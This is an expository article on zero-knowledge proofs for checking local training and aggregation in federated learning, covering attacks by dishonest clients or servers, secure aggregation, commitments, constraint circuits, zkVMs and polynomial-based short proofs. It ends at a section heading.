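# Zero-knowledge proofs of local training and aggregation in federated learning: general-purpose systems and short proofs

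## Federated learning and the problem of unchecked work

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not want to hand over. The parties may be a handful of hospitals with patient records, or millions of phones with their owners' messages. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. The raw data stays where it is, but the server cannot tell whether a party trained on real data, or trained at all, and the parties cannot tell whether the server merged what they sent. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s, let one party prove a claim about secret data to another without revealing the data. Researchers have been trying to use them to let the parties and the server check each other's work.

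McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, and they noted that users would still have to place some trust in the server. Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems. Google has launched more than thirty language models trained with federated learning for its phone keyboard, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024).

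### One round of training

A party that holds data and trains on it is a client, and the server that merges the results is the aggregator. Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey that grew out of a workshop at Google, describe a typical round on phones roughly like this:

1. The aggregator picks n clients, usually between 50 and 5,000 out of millions, from the phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
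2. The clients download the current global model, which is a list of d numbers called parameters, together with a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means some steps of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the model's error on a small batch of examples. The difference between the new parameters and the old ones is the client's update, a vector of d numbers.
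4. The aggregator averages the updates and adds the result to the global model.

Then the next round starts from the new model. A model typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

The average in step 4 gives more weight to clients with more data. If client i has mᵢ training examples and all n clients together have m, the new model θ′ follows from the old model θ and the updates u₁, …, uₙ by

θ′ = θ + (m₁/m)·u₁ + (m₂/m)·u₂ + … + (mₙ/m)·uₙ

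This is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. (McMahan and colleagues wrote it as an average of the clients' whole models, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.) The clients also supply the counts mᵢ, so a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

### How one party can change the result

Suppose three hospitals with equal amounts of data train a toy model with two parameters. Their honest updates are (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), and the average is (2, 1).

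Hospital 3 wants the model to move by (1, 2), so it submits (−1, 4) instead of its real update, and the average comes out as (1, 2). The hospital can produce any average U, however large, by submitting 3U minus the other two updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that a single dishonest participant can make a weighted sum equal any vector, whatever fixed non-zero weights the aggregator uses.

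Their attacker knows what everyone else submitted. A real attacker may not, but can succeed without knowing it. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) simulated a digit-recognition task with 30 clients in each round and let one of them try to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that shows only on inputs the attacker chooses (here, reading a 7 as a 1). The client trained on both normal and mislabelled images, multiplied its update by 30 so that averaging would not dilute it, and succeeded in a single round. On a photograph task with 40 clients in each round, multiplying the update by 100 had the same result.

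An aggregator might suspect an update that is thirty times too large, but (−1, 4) looks ordinary, and hospital 3 may simply have unusual patients. Clients' data are expected to differ, and the aggregator can't redo the training because it has no copy of the data. A client that skips the training and sends a plausible update is even harder to spot. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists this "fake training" among the standard problems, since the client receives the finished model without doing the training.

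Now suppose the hospitals are honest but the aggregator cheats. It throws away hospital 1's update, averages the other two, and announces the result, (2.5, 0.5), as the average of all three. Hospital 1 knows that it sent (1, 2), so it can work out that the other two updates must add up to (6.5, −0.5). That total is possible, so hospital 1 can't detect the lie, and neither can the other two hospitals. All three could catch it by comparing their updates, but that would reveal to each other what they joined the scheme to keep private. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) also considers an aggregator that re-weights or replaces updates, or tampers with the decision about which ones to exclude as outliers.

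Testing the finished model is not enough to catch all this. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), cite a theoretical result showing that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. They conclude that the evidence has to concern the training and aggregation process, and that good test scores cannot replace such evidence.

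### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

In the setup described so far, the aggregator sees every update, which is a privacy problem. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model that has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed. The aggregator needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a protocol that lets it learn the sum without learning any individual update.

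The usual method is masking. In our example, the first coordinates of the three honest updates are 1, 3 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of hospitals privately agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Hospitals 1 and 2 draw 40, hospitals 1 and 3 draw 75, and hospitals 2 and 3 draw 18.

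| Hospital | Secret value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +40, +75 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | −40, +18 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 | −75, −18 | 9 |

The aggregator receives 16, 81 and 9, each of which looks random on its own. It adds them and gets 106, which is 6 modulo 100. Because the masks cancel, this equals 1 + 3 + 2, the sum of the unmasked values.

Phones often drop out partway through a round, and then the masks do not cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client split its secrets into shares and distribute them among the other clients, so that enough of the remaining clients can together rebuild the missing masks. A second mask on each update prevents the aggregator from reading the update by falsely declaring the client lost and using the rebuilt masks. Their protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters,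 each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

If hospital 3 cheats as before, using −1 in place of 2, it sends 6 instead of 9. Both numbers look random to the aggregator, so it can't detect the change, and the total comes out as 3. Bonawitz and colleagues did not set out to prevent this. All of their threat models assume that clients follow the protocol, and they require a correct sum only when every party is honest. The aggregator can also still announce any total.

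Masking also removes defences that depend on seeing individual updates. An aggregator that can see the updates can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of any single outlier, such as the median of each coordinate or Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues that picks the update closest to its neighbours. These rules don't establish that a client did its training, but they limit the damage from updates that look odd. Because they compare individual updates, running them on hidden updates would require cryptographic protocols for computing arbitrary functions of secret inputs, and Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive. The conflict remains in the work of Lesaignoux and colleagues. Their protocol proves that the aggregator excluded outliers correctly, but it lets the aggregator see every update, and they leave secure aggregation out of scope.

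### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Before a client proves something about hidden data, it must fix the data with a *commitment*, or it could choose convenient values afterwards. The commitment is a value C that the client computes from the data and publishes. It is *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the data from C, and *binding*, meaning the client cannot later pass off different data as what it committed to.

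The Pedersen commitment is a common example. To commit to a number v, the client draws a fresh random number r and publishes

C = v·G + r·H

where G and H are fixed public elements of a group, a set whose elements one can add together. The group is such that getting from r to r·H is easy and getting back from r·H to r is infeasible. To open the commitment the client reveals v and r, and anyone can redo the sum. Opening it to a second value would require knowing which multiple of G equals H, so the scheme is safe as long as nobody knows that. Pedersen commitments also add up: C₁ + C₂ + C₃ is a commitment to v₁ + v₂ + v₃, with r₁ + r₂ + r₃ as its random number.

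In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a public claim, called the *statement*, is true. The prover holds secret values, called the *witness*, that make it true. Formally, w is a witness for the statement x if R(x; w) = 1, where R is a relation that anyone with all the inputs could compute. In the hospital example, with the aggregator as prover, x is the three hospitals' commitments and the announced average, and w is the three updates and the random numbers behind the commitments. R checks that the updates match the commitments and that their average is the one announced.

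Avent and colleagues define such a proof by three properties. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects whatever the prover tries, though in practice cryptographers allow a negligible chance of error. *Zero-knowledge* means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, somebody who knew only the statement could have faked a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one, so the record cannot contain the witness.

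Soundness as just defined is a little too weak for Pedersen commitments, because for any C and any v, some r fits. The claim that "there are updates matching these commitments whose average is (2.5, 0.5)" is therefore true no matter what the hospitals committed to. The aggregator has to show that it *knows* such updates and their random numbers, and it could know them for a false average only if it had broken the binding property. A protocol with this stronger guarantee is called a proof of knowledge, and Lesaignoux and colleagues include the guarantee in their definition. With it, the aggregator that dropped hospital 1 cannot prove its false average, provided that the statement includes all three commitments and the hospitals can see that it does.

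### Two directions, and a case for general-purpose systems

In their survey, Avent and colleagues saw two uses for such proofs in federated learning. The aggregator could prove to the clients that it kept its promises, for example that it added up their inputs or added the noise that protects individuals' privacy. The clients could prove to the aggregator that their inputs and behaviour follow the protocol. The survey's examples for clients cover only limited claims, such as that an input lies in a certain range or that a client has encrypted its data correctly. Hospital 3's dishonest update, (−1, 4), would pass a check that every coordinate lies between −5 and 5. To prevent this, the hospital would have to prove that its update came from the prescribed training on its own data. For that stronger claim, Avent and colleagues suggest hardware, such as a phone that certifies that it computed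 an update from pictures its own camera took.

The simplest practical proof systems are each designed for a single relation. A Schnorr proof, for example, uses three messages to show that the prover knows the number k for which D = k·H. The prover picks a random number a and sends A = a·H. The verifier replies with a random number c. The prover answers z = a + c·k, and the verifier checks that z·H = A + c·D. The random a hides k. A prover who could answer two different values of c for the same A could calculate k from the answers, so they must already know it. Sigma protocols extend this three-message pattern to other algebraic relations.

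For the plain sum, the aggregator needs only a Schnorr proof. The verifier adds the three commitments to the first coordinates and subtracts 6·G for the announced total of 6. If the total is right, the G terms cancel, leaving (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)·H, and the aggregator proves that it knows r₁ + r₂ + r₃. If the total is wrong, a multiple of G remains and the proof fails.

But the relation no longer has this shape if the sum is replaced by a median, or if a client must prove a step of training through a neural network. Designers can handle more cases by combining many small protocols, as Lesaignoux and colleagues do with products and comparisons, but they have to redo the work when the aggregation rule or the model changes. A general-purpose system can handle any computation written as additions and multiplications. Avent and colleagues favor such systems in their survey solely for this breadth. They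 write that Schnorr proofs and Sigma protocols have plenty of uses in specific settings, but that a system for any function is "a much more broadly applicable tool", including for federated learning. They discuss only general-purpose systems after that. They did not compare the efficiency of the two approaches on a federated learning task, so their argument leaves open whether a specialized protocol would be more efficient for a given task.

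They reported that general-purpose proofs could be as short as a few hundred bytes and that a verifier could check one in milliseconds, "regardless of the size of the statement being proved". They later qualified this, since a verifier has to process at least the inputs to the computation, and for the aggregator's work these are large (n updates of d numbers each). They also noted that generating a proof takes the prover considerably more work than doing the computation. The systems with the shortest proofs need a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters from a secret that nobody may keep. A client who wants to check the aggregator also has trouble obtaining a statement it can trust, because the statement involves the other clients' inputs. They concluded that efficient use of zero-knowledge proofs in federated learning "remains a challenging open question".

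Deployed systems have done little to address the problem of unchecked work. In their table of progress on privacy, Daly and colleagues give verifiability the same entry for 2021 to 2024 as for 2017 to 2020, and they propose trusted hardware as the remedy. Researchers have made more progress, especially on aggregation. In 2026 Rizzini and colleagues judged proofs of correct aggregation comparatively mature, while proofs of correct training still required heavy computation and rarely scaled to modern models.

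## Writing a training or aggregation step as a provable statement

A general-purpose proof system proves only that the prover knows values that satisfy a given circuit. A circuit is a computation written as additions and multiplications over a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime p. A median or a step of neural-network training must first be rewritten as a circuit before it can be proved. The rewriting greatly affects how much computation the proof takes. It also determines what the proof establishes, because a prover can produce valid proofs of false results if the circuit omits a necessary condition.

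### Circuits and constraints

Every computation with a known limit on its length has a circuit, because a computer only combines bits and field arithmetic can reproduce any operation on bits. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a is "not a", a·b is "a and b", and a + b − a·b is "a or b". Copying out the computer's logic this way for every step would produce an enormous circuit, so practical circuits work directly on whole numbers where possible.

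To make a proof, the prover runs the computation and records the value at every gate. Some of these values are public and belong to the statement, and the rest form the witness. The proof system then condenses the checks on all the gates into a few checks on polynomials. The circuit only needs to check an answer, not show how the prover found it, and checking is often easier than computing. For example, to prove that c is a divided by b, the circuit only needs to check that b is not zero and that b·c = a.

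A common format for circuits is the *rank-1 constraint system*, or R1CS. It puts the number 1 and all the values of the computation into one long vector z. Each constraint then has the form

(a·z) × (b·z) = c·z

where a, b and c are fixed, public vectors of coefficients, and a·z is the sum of the values in z weighted by those coefficients. A single constraint can therefore hold one multiplication of two secret values and any number of additions. In the example of the three hospitals, whose updates had first coordinates 1, 3 and 2, the average A needs only the constraint (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) × 1 = 3·A, or 6 = 3·2. With a thousand hospitals it would still be one constraint for each parameter of the model.

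Other formats arrange the values in a table. Plonk-style systems allow more complicated equations within a row, while AIR (algebraic intermediate representation) applies the same equations to each pair of consecutive rows, which suits repetitive computations. Most tools for neural networks use Plonk-style systems. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, a 2026 paper, used two Plonk-style compilers for its experiments. It reports no known mature R1CS framework for running neural networks, so it built its five small R1CS circuits from templates.

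### One gradient step, constraint by constraint

A simple example is a model with a single parameter w that predicts y as w·x. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)², and its slope with respect to w is (w·x − y)·x. A client starts from w = 0.5 and has one training example, x = 2 and y = 3. The prediction is 1, the error is −2 and the slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the client subtracts 0.1 × (−4) from w and gets w′ = 0.9.

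Circuits work with whole numbers, so the client uses *fixed-point* arithmetic, multiplying every value by a fixed scale, here 10. The inputs become W = 5, X = 20 and Y = 30, and the learning rate becomes 1. The circuit represents a negative number by adding the field's prime to it. With the small example prime 1009, −20 becomes 989. By convention, 1 to 504 represent positive numbers and 505 to 1008 represent negative ones.

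Multiplying two scaled numbers multiplies their scales too. The product 5 × 20 = 100 stands for 1.00 at scale 100, and the client has to divide by 10 to get back to scale 10. Division in a field does not round the way ordinary division does, so the prover supplies a quotient Q and a remainder r, and the circuit requires that the product equal 10·Q + r. The whole training step then takes four constraints:

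| Quantity | Constraint | In whole numbers | Modulo 1009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | W × X = 10·Q₁ + r₁ | 5 × 20 = 10·10 + 0 | 100 = 100 |
| Slope | (Q₁ − Y) × X = 10·Q₂ + r₂ | −20 × 20 = 10·(−40) + 0 | 989 × 20 = 609 = 10·969 |
| Change in w | 1 × Q₂ = 10·Q₃ + r₃ | −40 = 10·(−4) + 0 | 969 = 10·1005 |
| New parameter | (W − Q₃) × 1 = W′ | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 1005 = 9 |

The result, 9, stands for 0.9. In the notation above, z is (1, W, X, Y, Q₁, r₁, Q₂, r₂, Q₃, r₃, W′). For the slope, a has a 1 at Q₁ and a −1 at Y, b has a 1 at X, and c has a 10 at Q₂ and a 1 at r₂.

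Besides these four constraints, the circuit must limit every remainder to the range 0 to 9. Otherwise, a dishonest client could write 100 = 10·3 + 70 and claim 0.3 as the prediction. The circuit must also limit the quotients, because a quotient of −91 with a remainder of 1 gives −909, which equals 100 modulo 1009. If Q has to lie between −50 and 49, then 10·Q + r can take 1,000 values, from −500 to 499. No two of them are equal modulo 1009, so only the correct quotient and remainder satisfy the constraints.

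The range checks need far more constraints than the arithmetic. A circuit can force a value D to be a digit from 0 to 9 by requiring D × (D − 1) × … × (D − 9) = 0, which takes nine rank-1 constraints. Each remainder is one digit, and each quotient, after adding 50, is two digits. The three divisions therefore have nine digits to check, which takes 81 constraints, compared with four for the training step itself. The circuit also has to limit W, X and Y so that no product leaves the range from −500 to 499.

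*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a proof system for neural-network training, uses the same division with remainder but makes the scale a power of two. A remainder then fills a whole number of bits, and a single constraint, B × (B − 1) = 0, forces B to be 0 or 1. Real provers also use fields larger than 1009, with numbers of about 256 bits or, in some recent systems, 31 to 64 bits, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

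### Comparisons, activation functions and loops

Between its layers, a neural network applies a non-linear function to each value, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU is awkward to express in a field, where only convention determines which numbers count as negative. Sun and colleagues have the prover split each value into bits, with a negative weight on the highest bit. In eight bits, −20 is −128 + 64 + 32 + 8 + 4, so its highest bit, B, is 1, while for 10 it is 0. The circuit then requires the output to be (1 − B) × value, which gives 0 for −20 and 10 for 10. Training also passes slopes backwards through the network, and the circuit multiplies those by the same factor, 1 − B.

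Comparing two numbers means finding the sign of their difference, so it needs the same bits. A median needs many comparisons. To prove that the median of 1, 3 and 2 is 2, the aggregator can supply the sorted list 1, 2, 3. Two comparisons show that the list is in order. Three equations show that it contains the original numbers, because both lists have the sum 6, the product 6 and the sum of pairwise products 11. The aggregator would have to repeat this for each of the d parameters, and each list gets longer with more clients.

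Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided medians for this reason. They took an existing method for filtering suspicious updates and replaced the steps that were hard to prove. In the basic version, the aggregator measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the sum of all updates, and drops updates that score below a fixed threshold. The proof needs mostly linear relations, plus one threshold comparison per client.

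For functions such as the exponential, designers often use *lookup tables*, which list every allowed input with its output. The prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table. Xia and colleagues explain that the prover's work grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would have over four billion, so provers may split large numbers into smaller pieces and look up each piece.

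Branches and loops are awkward to express because a circuit has a fixed shape. If a program branches on the data, the circuit must contain both branches and select one result with a bit B: B × (first result) + (1 − B) × (second result). If a client trains until the error falls below some level, the designer must choose a maximum number of steps and include them all in the circuit, with a bit that switches off the steps after the stopping point. The prover does the work for the maximum number of steps each time, even if training stops earlier. Random choices, such as which examples go into a batch, also need rules, or the client could pick whichever examples it likes.

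Most training uses floating-point numbers, which combine several of these problems. Each consists of digits and an exponent, as in 1.5 × 2⁷. To add two of them, a processor shifts one until the exponents match, adds, rounds, and may shift again. The size of each shift depends on the data, so a circuit needs bit decompositions and comparisons for every addition. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured all convert models to whole numbers or fixed-point first. The client therefore has to redo its training step in field arithmetic to obtain the witness, even if it has already trained on ordinary hardware.

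The witness also contains every intermediate value, which makes it much larger than the model. Xia and colleagues' system proves single steps of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and this fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the system processes one layer at a time. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

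### Rounding, and proofs for approximate arithmetic

The rounding rule determines which result counts as correct. Suppose the client's example has x = 2.3 instead of 2. The exact training step gives w′ = 0.9255. The circuit above, with remainders from 0 to 9, rounds down three times and gives 1.0. With remainders from −5 to 4, the circuit rounds to the nearest whole number and gives 0.9. A client could prove 1.0 with the first circuit but not 0.9, although 0.9 is closer to the exact answer. Real systems use much finer scales, so the errors are smaller, but the proof still concerns the rounded computation and does not bound its distance from the exact one.

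In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) constructed proofs of a different statement, that the claimed output y is close to the exact output C(x) of a circuit C. The verifier always accepts an honest prover if y is within a threshold Δ₀ of C(x), and rejects any prover with high probability if y is more than a larger threshold Δ away. There is no guarantee between the two thresholds. The prover and verifier both calculate with limited precision throughout, whereas earlier systems for real-valued data use exact arithmetic in the proof itself, even those that support floating-point operations.

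Adding a tolerance to an ordinary proof would not be safe. Ordinary proofs rely on a non-zero polynomial of low degree rarely being zero at a random point. Once the verifier accepts small errors, a dishonest prover needs only a polynomial that is small at that point, and it can shrink its error a little in every round. Earlier in 2026, Bitan and colleagues solved this problem for large sums. Das and colleagues extended the solution to whole circuits, whose layers could otherwise compound the errors. They evaluate all polynomials at complex numbers on the unit circle, where they can bound how often a polynomial is small. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the last check, so that a large error in the output remains large at that check.

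This result is theoretical for now. The precision sufficient for the proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the circuit. The zero-knowledge version exchanges an amount of data that grows almost in proportion to the length of the witness, and a client's witness includes its training data. The circuits consist of additions and multiplications of complex numbers, so functions such as ReLU need separate treatment.

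### Hand-built circuits and virtual machines

Writing constraints by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss one. Compilers can generate some of them automatically. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKML, which translates models written in the machine learning framework TensorFlow into circuits, and EZKL, which starts from the computational graphs that common frameworks export. These tools still produce a new circuit for each model. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) instead uses one set of constraints for all programs.

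Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) explain how a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) works in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*. A developer writes an ordinary program and compiles it into instructions for a standard processor design, usually RISC-V. The prover runs the program and records the processor's state in a table, with one row for each instruction. Fixed constraints define what each type of instruction must do, and the prover shows that the whole table satisfies them. SP1 and RISC Zero, the two zkVMs tested in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025), can run programs written in C or Rust.

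A zkVM can handle a loop of unknown length because the table gets one row per program step. But everything else takes more work to prove. In the hand-built circuit, W × X takes one constraint plus range checks. In a zkVM, it is an instruction on 32-bit numbers, which wrap around at 2³² rather than p. The constraints have to reproduce this behaviour by splitting numbers into bytes and checking each byte against a lookup table. They also have to check that the program fetched the right numbers.

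zkVMs have become much faster, largely because blockchain developers want to prove that blocks of transactions are valid. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reported for the Ethereum Foundation that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and that zkVMs could prove 99% of Ethereum's blocks in under 10 seconds on the intended hardware. Ethproofs (2025), a project that tracks this work, counted four teams that managed this with computers costing less than $100,000. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* described a trial on a test network with 16 consumer graphics cards, eight for each of two versions of the Ethereum software. That month Microsoft also presented Magnetar, which supports standard programming languages and, according to Potts (2026), in *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready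 zero-knowledge proofs*, offers security against quantum computers.

Checking transactions is very different from training a neural network, and these provers have no private data to protect because the blocks are public. Machine learning in a zkVM has been on a much smaller scale. In *PAC to the Future* (2026), a RISC Zero program trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 50 points with at most ten features each. It does this to work out how much noise to add for privacy.

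Work on large models has relied on more specialized designs. Jolt Atlas, for example, adapts the approach of the Jolt zkVM to operations on whole arrays of numbers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular language model produced a response. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it handles 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one H100 graphics card for a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve covers only the running of a finished model, which involves neither the backward pass nor the parameter updates of training.

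A zkVM spares application developers from writing constraints, but a mistake in its own constraints can affect every program that runs on it. Wen and colleagues describe one such mistake in the zkVM OpenVM. An instruction that adds −1 stores it as the 12-bit number 4095, which the zkVM splits into 255 + 15·256. The constraints did not check that the multiplier of 256 was at most 15. A dishonest prover could replace 15 with 31, which turns 4095 into 8191, and prove a result that the program never produced. The missing check is like omitting the limit on the quotients in the training step above, and it is hard to notice because honest runs give correct results. Of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, 28 were of this type, where the constraints accept a false execution. Wen and colleagues found 14 new bugs with an automated search, and the developers have fixed them all.

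Kadianakis wrote that many of Ethereum's zkVMs rely on unproven conjectures and that researchers had recently disproved some of them, so a system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80. Each bit lost halves the work an attacker needs. The Ethereum Foundation asked for 100 bits of proven security by May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) added detailed requirements for how teams must document their designs.

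### Seven claims about a round of training

A circuit can express many statements about federated learning, and proving one often does not prove the others. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish seven claims, four about a client and three about the aggregator. They examined 13 systems, seven using zero-knowledge proofs and six using trusted hardware.

| Claim | Meaning | Work grows with | Systems, out of 13 | Of these, with zero-knowledge proofs |
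|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client has committed to a dataset that fits the declared policy | mᵢ | 2 | 1 |
| Training correctness | The update comes from the declared training procedure, the current global model and the committed data | passes over the data × mᵢ × d | 6 | 2 |
| Update admissibility | The update respects declared limits, such as a maximum size | d | 5 | 3 |
| Freshness | The evidence belongs to this round, so nobody can reuse it in another | constant | 1 | 0 |
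| Correct admission | The aggregator admitted exactly the updates that passed the checks | n | 2 | 0 |
| Correct aggregation | The new global model follows from the admitted updates by the declared rule | n × d | 10 | 6 |
| Non-equivocation | The aggregator cannot show different results to different parties undetected | constant | 3 | 1 |

Here mᵢ is the number of training examples that client i holds, n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. The last column is based on the systems that Rizzini and colleagues list under each claim in their cost comparison. The gap between training and aggregation looks wider in this column than in the totals, because only two of the 13 systems, zkPPFL and Federify, use zero-knowledge proofs for training correctness, and both do so for very small models.

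Data binding and training correctness each prove little without the other. Suppose the client in the worked example would prefer w′ = 0.1 to 0.9. Without data binding, it can make up an example with x = 2 and y = −1 that satisfies all the constraints and range checks. To prevent this, the client must commit to its data beforehand, and the circuit must check that X and Y match the commitment. Data binding alone shows nothing about the update. Even together, the two claims do not show that the data is genuine, since the client may have committed to bad examples from the start.

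**Update admissibility** follows from training correctness only if the declared training procedure enforces the limits, for instance by shrinking any update that is too large. Admissibility does not imply training correctness, since hospital 3's dishonest update, (−1, 4), was also within the limits.

**Freshness** can be added to any of the other claims with little extra work. The public statement has to include the round number and the current global model, so that the previous round's proof fails verification. Otherwise, a client could train once and submit the same update and proof every round.

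An aggregator can prove correct aggregation without having admitted the right updates. The aggregator that dropped hospital 1 announced the correct average of the other two updates, so it could prove correct aggregation for a round that admitted only hospitals 2 and 3. Requiring correct admission as well rules this out if hospital 1's update passed the checks. One proof can cover both claims if the aggregation circuit verifies every client's proof, but otherwise the claims are independent.

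Non-equivocation needs a mechanism outside the circuit, because an aggregator could make two valid proofs for two different sets of clients and show each to a different audience. Rizzini and colleagues suggest a shared log in which everyone reads the same commitment to the new model.

The clients and the aggregator also both need to prove their work, because otherwise the aggregator could combine valid updates incorrectly or correctly average updates that clients made up.

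### Why special-purpose schemes stop at the sum

Rizzini and colleagues left out a group of schemes that check aggregation without a general-purpose proof system. One of the best known is VerifyNet, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020. It combines masked updates with a *homomorphic hash*, a short fingerprint that preserves addition. In its simplest form, the hash of a vector v = (v₁, …, v_d) is

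h(v) = v₁·G₁ + v₂·G₂ + … + v_d·G_d

where the G's are fixed elements of a group, as in a Pedersen commitment. The hash of a sum is then the sum of the hashes. The honest updates of the three hospitals, (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), add up to (6, 3), and their hashes add up to 6·G₁ + 3·G₂. Anyone who knows the three hashes can check the total this way, without any circuit.

The method works only for linear operations, so it cannot cover the other claims. The hash of a median or a ReLU cannot be computed from the hashes of its inputs. The method therefore cannot prove training correctness either. The hash fixes the update but does not connect it to the data or training steps behind it, so (−1, 4) has as valid a hash as (2, 1). The equation also does not determine whose hashes should be in the sum. Rizzini and colleagues conclude that such schemes cover correct aggregation only in part and cannot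 extend to correct admission, data binding or training correctness.

They also object that outsiders cannot do the checking in the excluded schemes. Verification there depends on secret parameters that a trusted authority gives to the participants, so a regulator without them cannot verify anything, even afterwards. This objection is specific to that setup and does not apply to additive commitments in general, since anyone can check the Schnorr proof for a sum of Pedersen commitments.

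Avoiding a circuit can be an advantage for a plain sum. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that such techniques are most efficient for linear computations. Rizzini and colleagues allow for a hybrid, in which a special-purpose scheme checks the sum and another mechanism covers the claims the scheme cannot express.

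## How a proof can be shorter than the computation

Short proofs combine all of a circuit's constraints into one equation between polynomials. If even one constraint fails, the two sides are different polynomials, which have different values at almost every point. The verifier therefore needs to compare the two sides at only one random point. Checking the constraints one at a time would take about as much work as the computation itself and would show the verifier the witness.

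### From many constraints to one equation

Take a circuit with two constraints, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, where all six numbers are secret. The prover numbers the constraints 1 and 2 and finds a polynomial L that gives the left factors, so that L(1) = 2 and L(2) = 4. L(x) = 2x does this. In the same way, R(x) = 2x + 1 gives the right factors, 3 and 5, and O(x) = 14x − 8 gives the results, 6 and 20. Then

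L(x)·R(x) − O(x) = 4x² − 12x + 8 = 4·(x − 1)·(x − 2)

The left side is zero at x = 1 because the first constraint holds, and at x = 2 because the second one does. Any polynomial that is zero at both points is a multiple of (x − 1)·(x − 2). With N constraints, the prover uses t(x) = (x − 1)·(x − 2)·…·(x − N), and all the constraints hold exactly when some polynomial h satisfies

L(x)·R(x) − O(x) = h(x)·t(x)

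In the example, h is 4. Suppose the prover falsely claims that 4 × 5 = 21. O becomes 15x − 9, and the left side becomes 4x² − 13x + 9, which is −1 at x = 2, so no h can satisfy the equation. If the prover still claims that h is 4, the two sides differ by 1 − x and agree only at x = 1. A verifier who tests a random point modulo 97 detects the lie with probability 96/97.

The general rule is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If a polynomial over a field F is not zero everywhere and has total degree at most k, its value at a random point is zero with probability at most k/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field (Katz, in *ZK Proofs*). The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term. With one variable, the lemma holds because a polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros. Applying the lemma to the difference of two polynomials shows that over a large field they are "either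 identical or different almost everywhere" (*SUMCHECK Quickie*, 2023).

The field has to be much larger than the degree. A circuit with a million constraints gives an equation of degree about two million. In a field with 256-bit numbers, a false equation passes the test with probability at most about 1 in 10⁷⁰. In a field with 31-bit numbers, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000, so systems that use such small fields for speed draw their random points from a larger field that contains the small one.

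The prover can't send the polynomials themselves, because they are as long as the computation and contain the witness. It also has to fix them before learning the test point, or it could choose false polynomials that agree at that point. The main families of short proofs differ mostly in how they solve these two problems.

All of these proof systems use a commitment much shorter than the data. There are more possible data than commitments, so different data must sometimes share a commitment, and the scheme is safe only because nobody can find such a case in practice. Cryptographers call a proof whose soundness depends on this difficulty an *argument*. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) points out that proofs secure against a prover with unlimited computing power cannot in general be shorter than the witness, unless some very surprising results in complexity theory hold. The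 term *zk-SNARK* stands for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof grows more slowly than the computation, and "non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message.

### Pairings and a hidden test point

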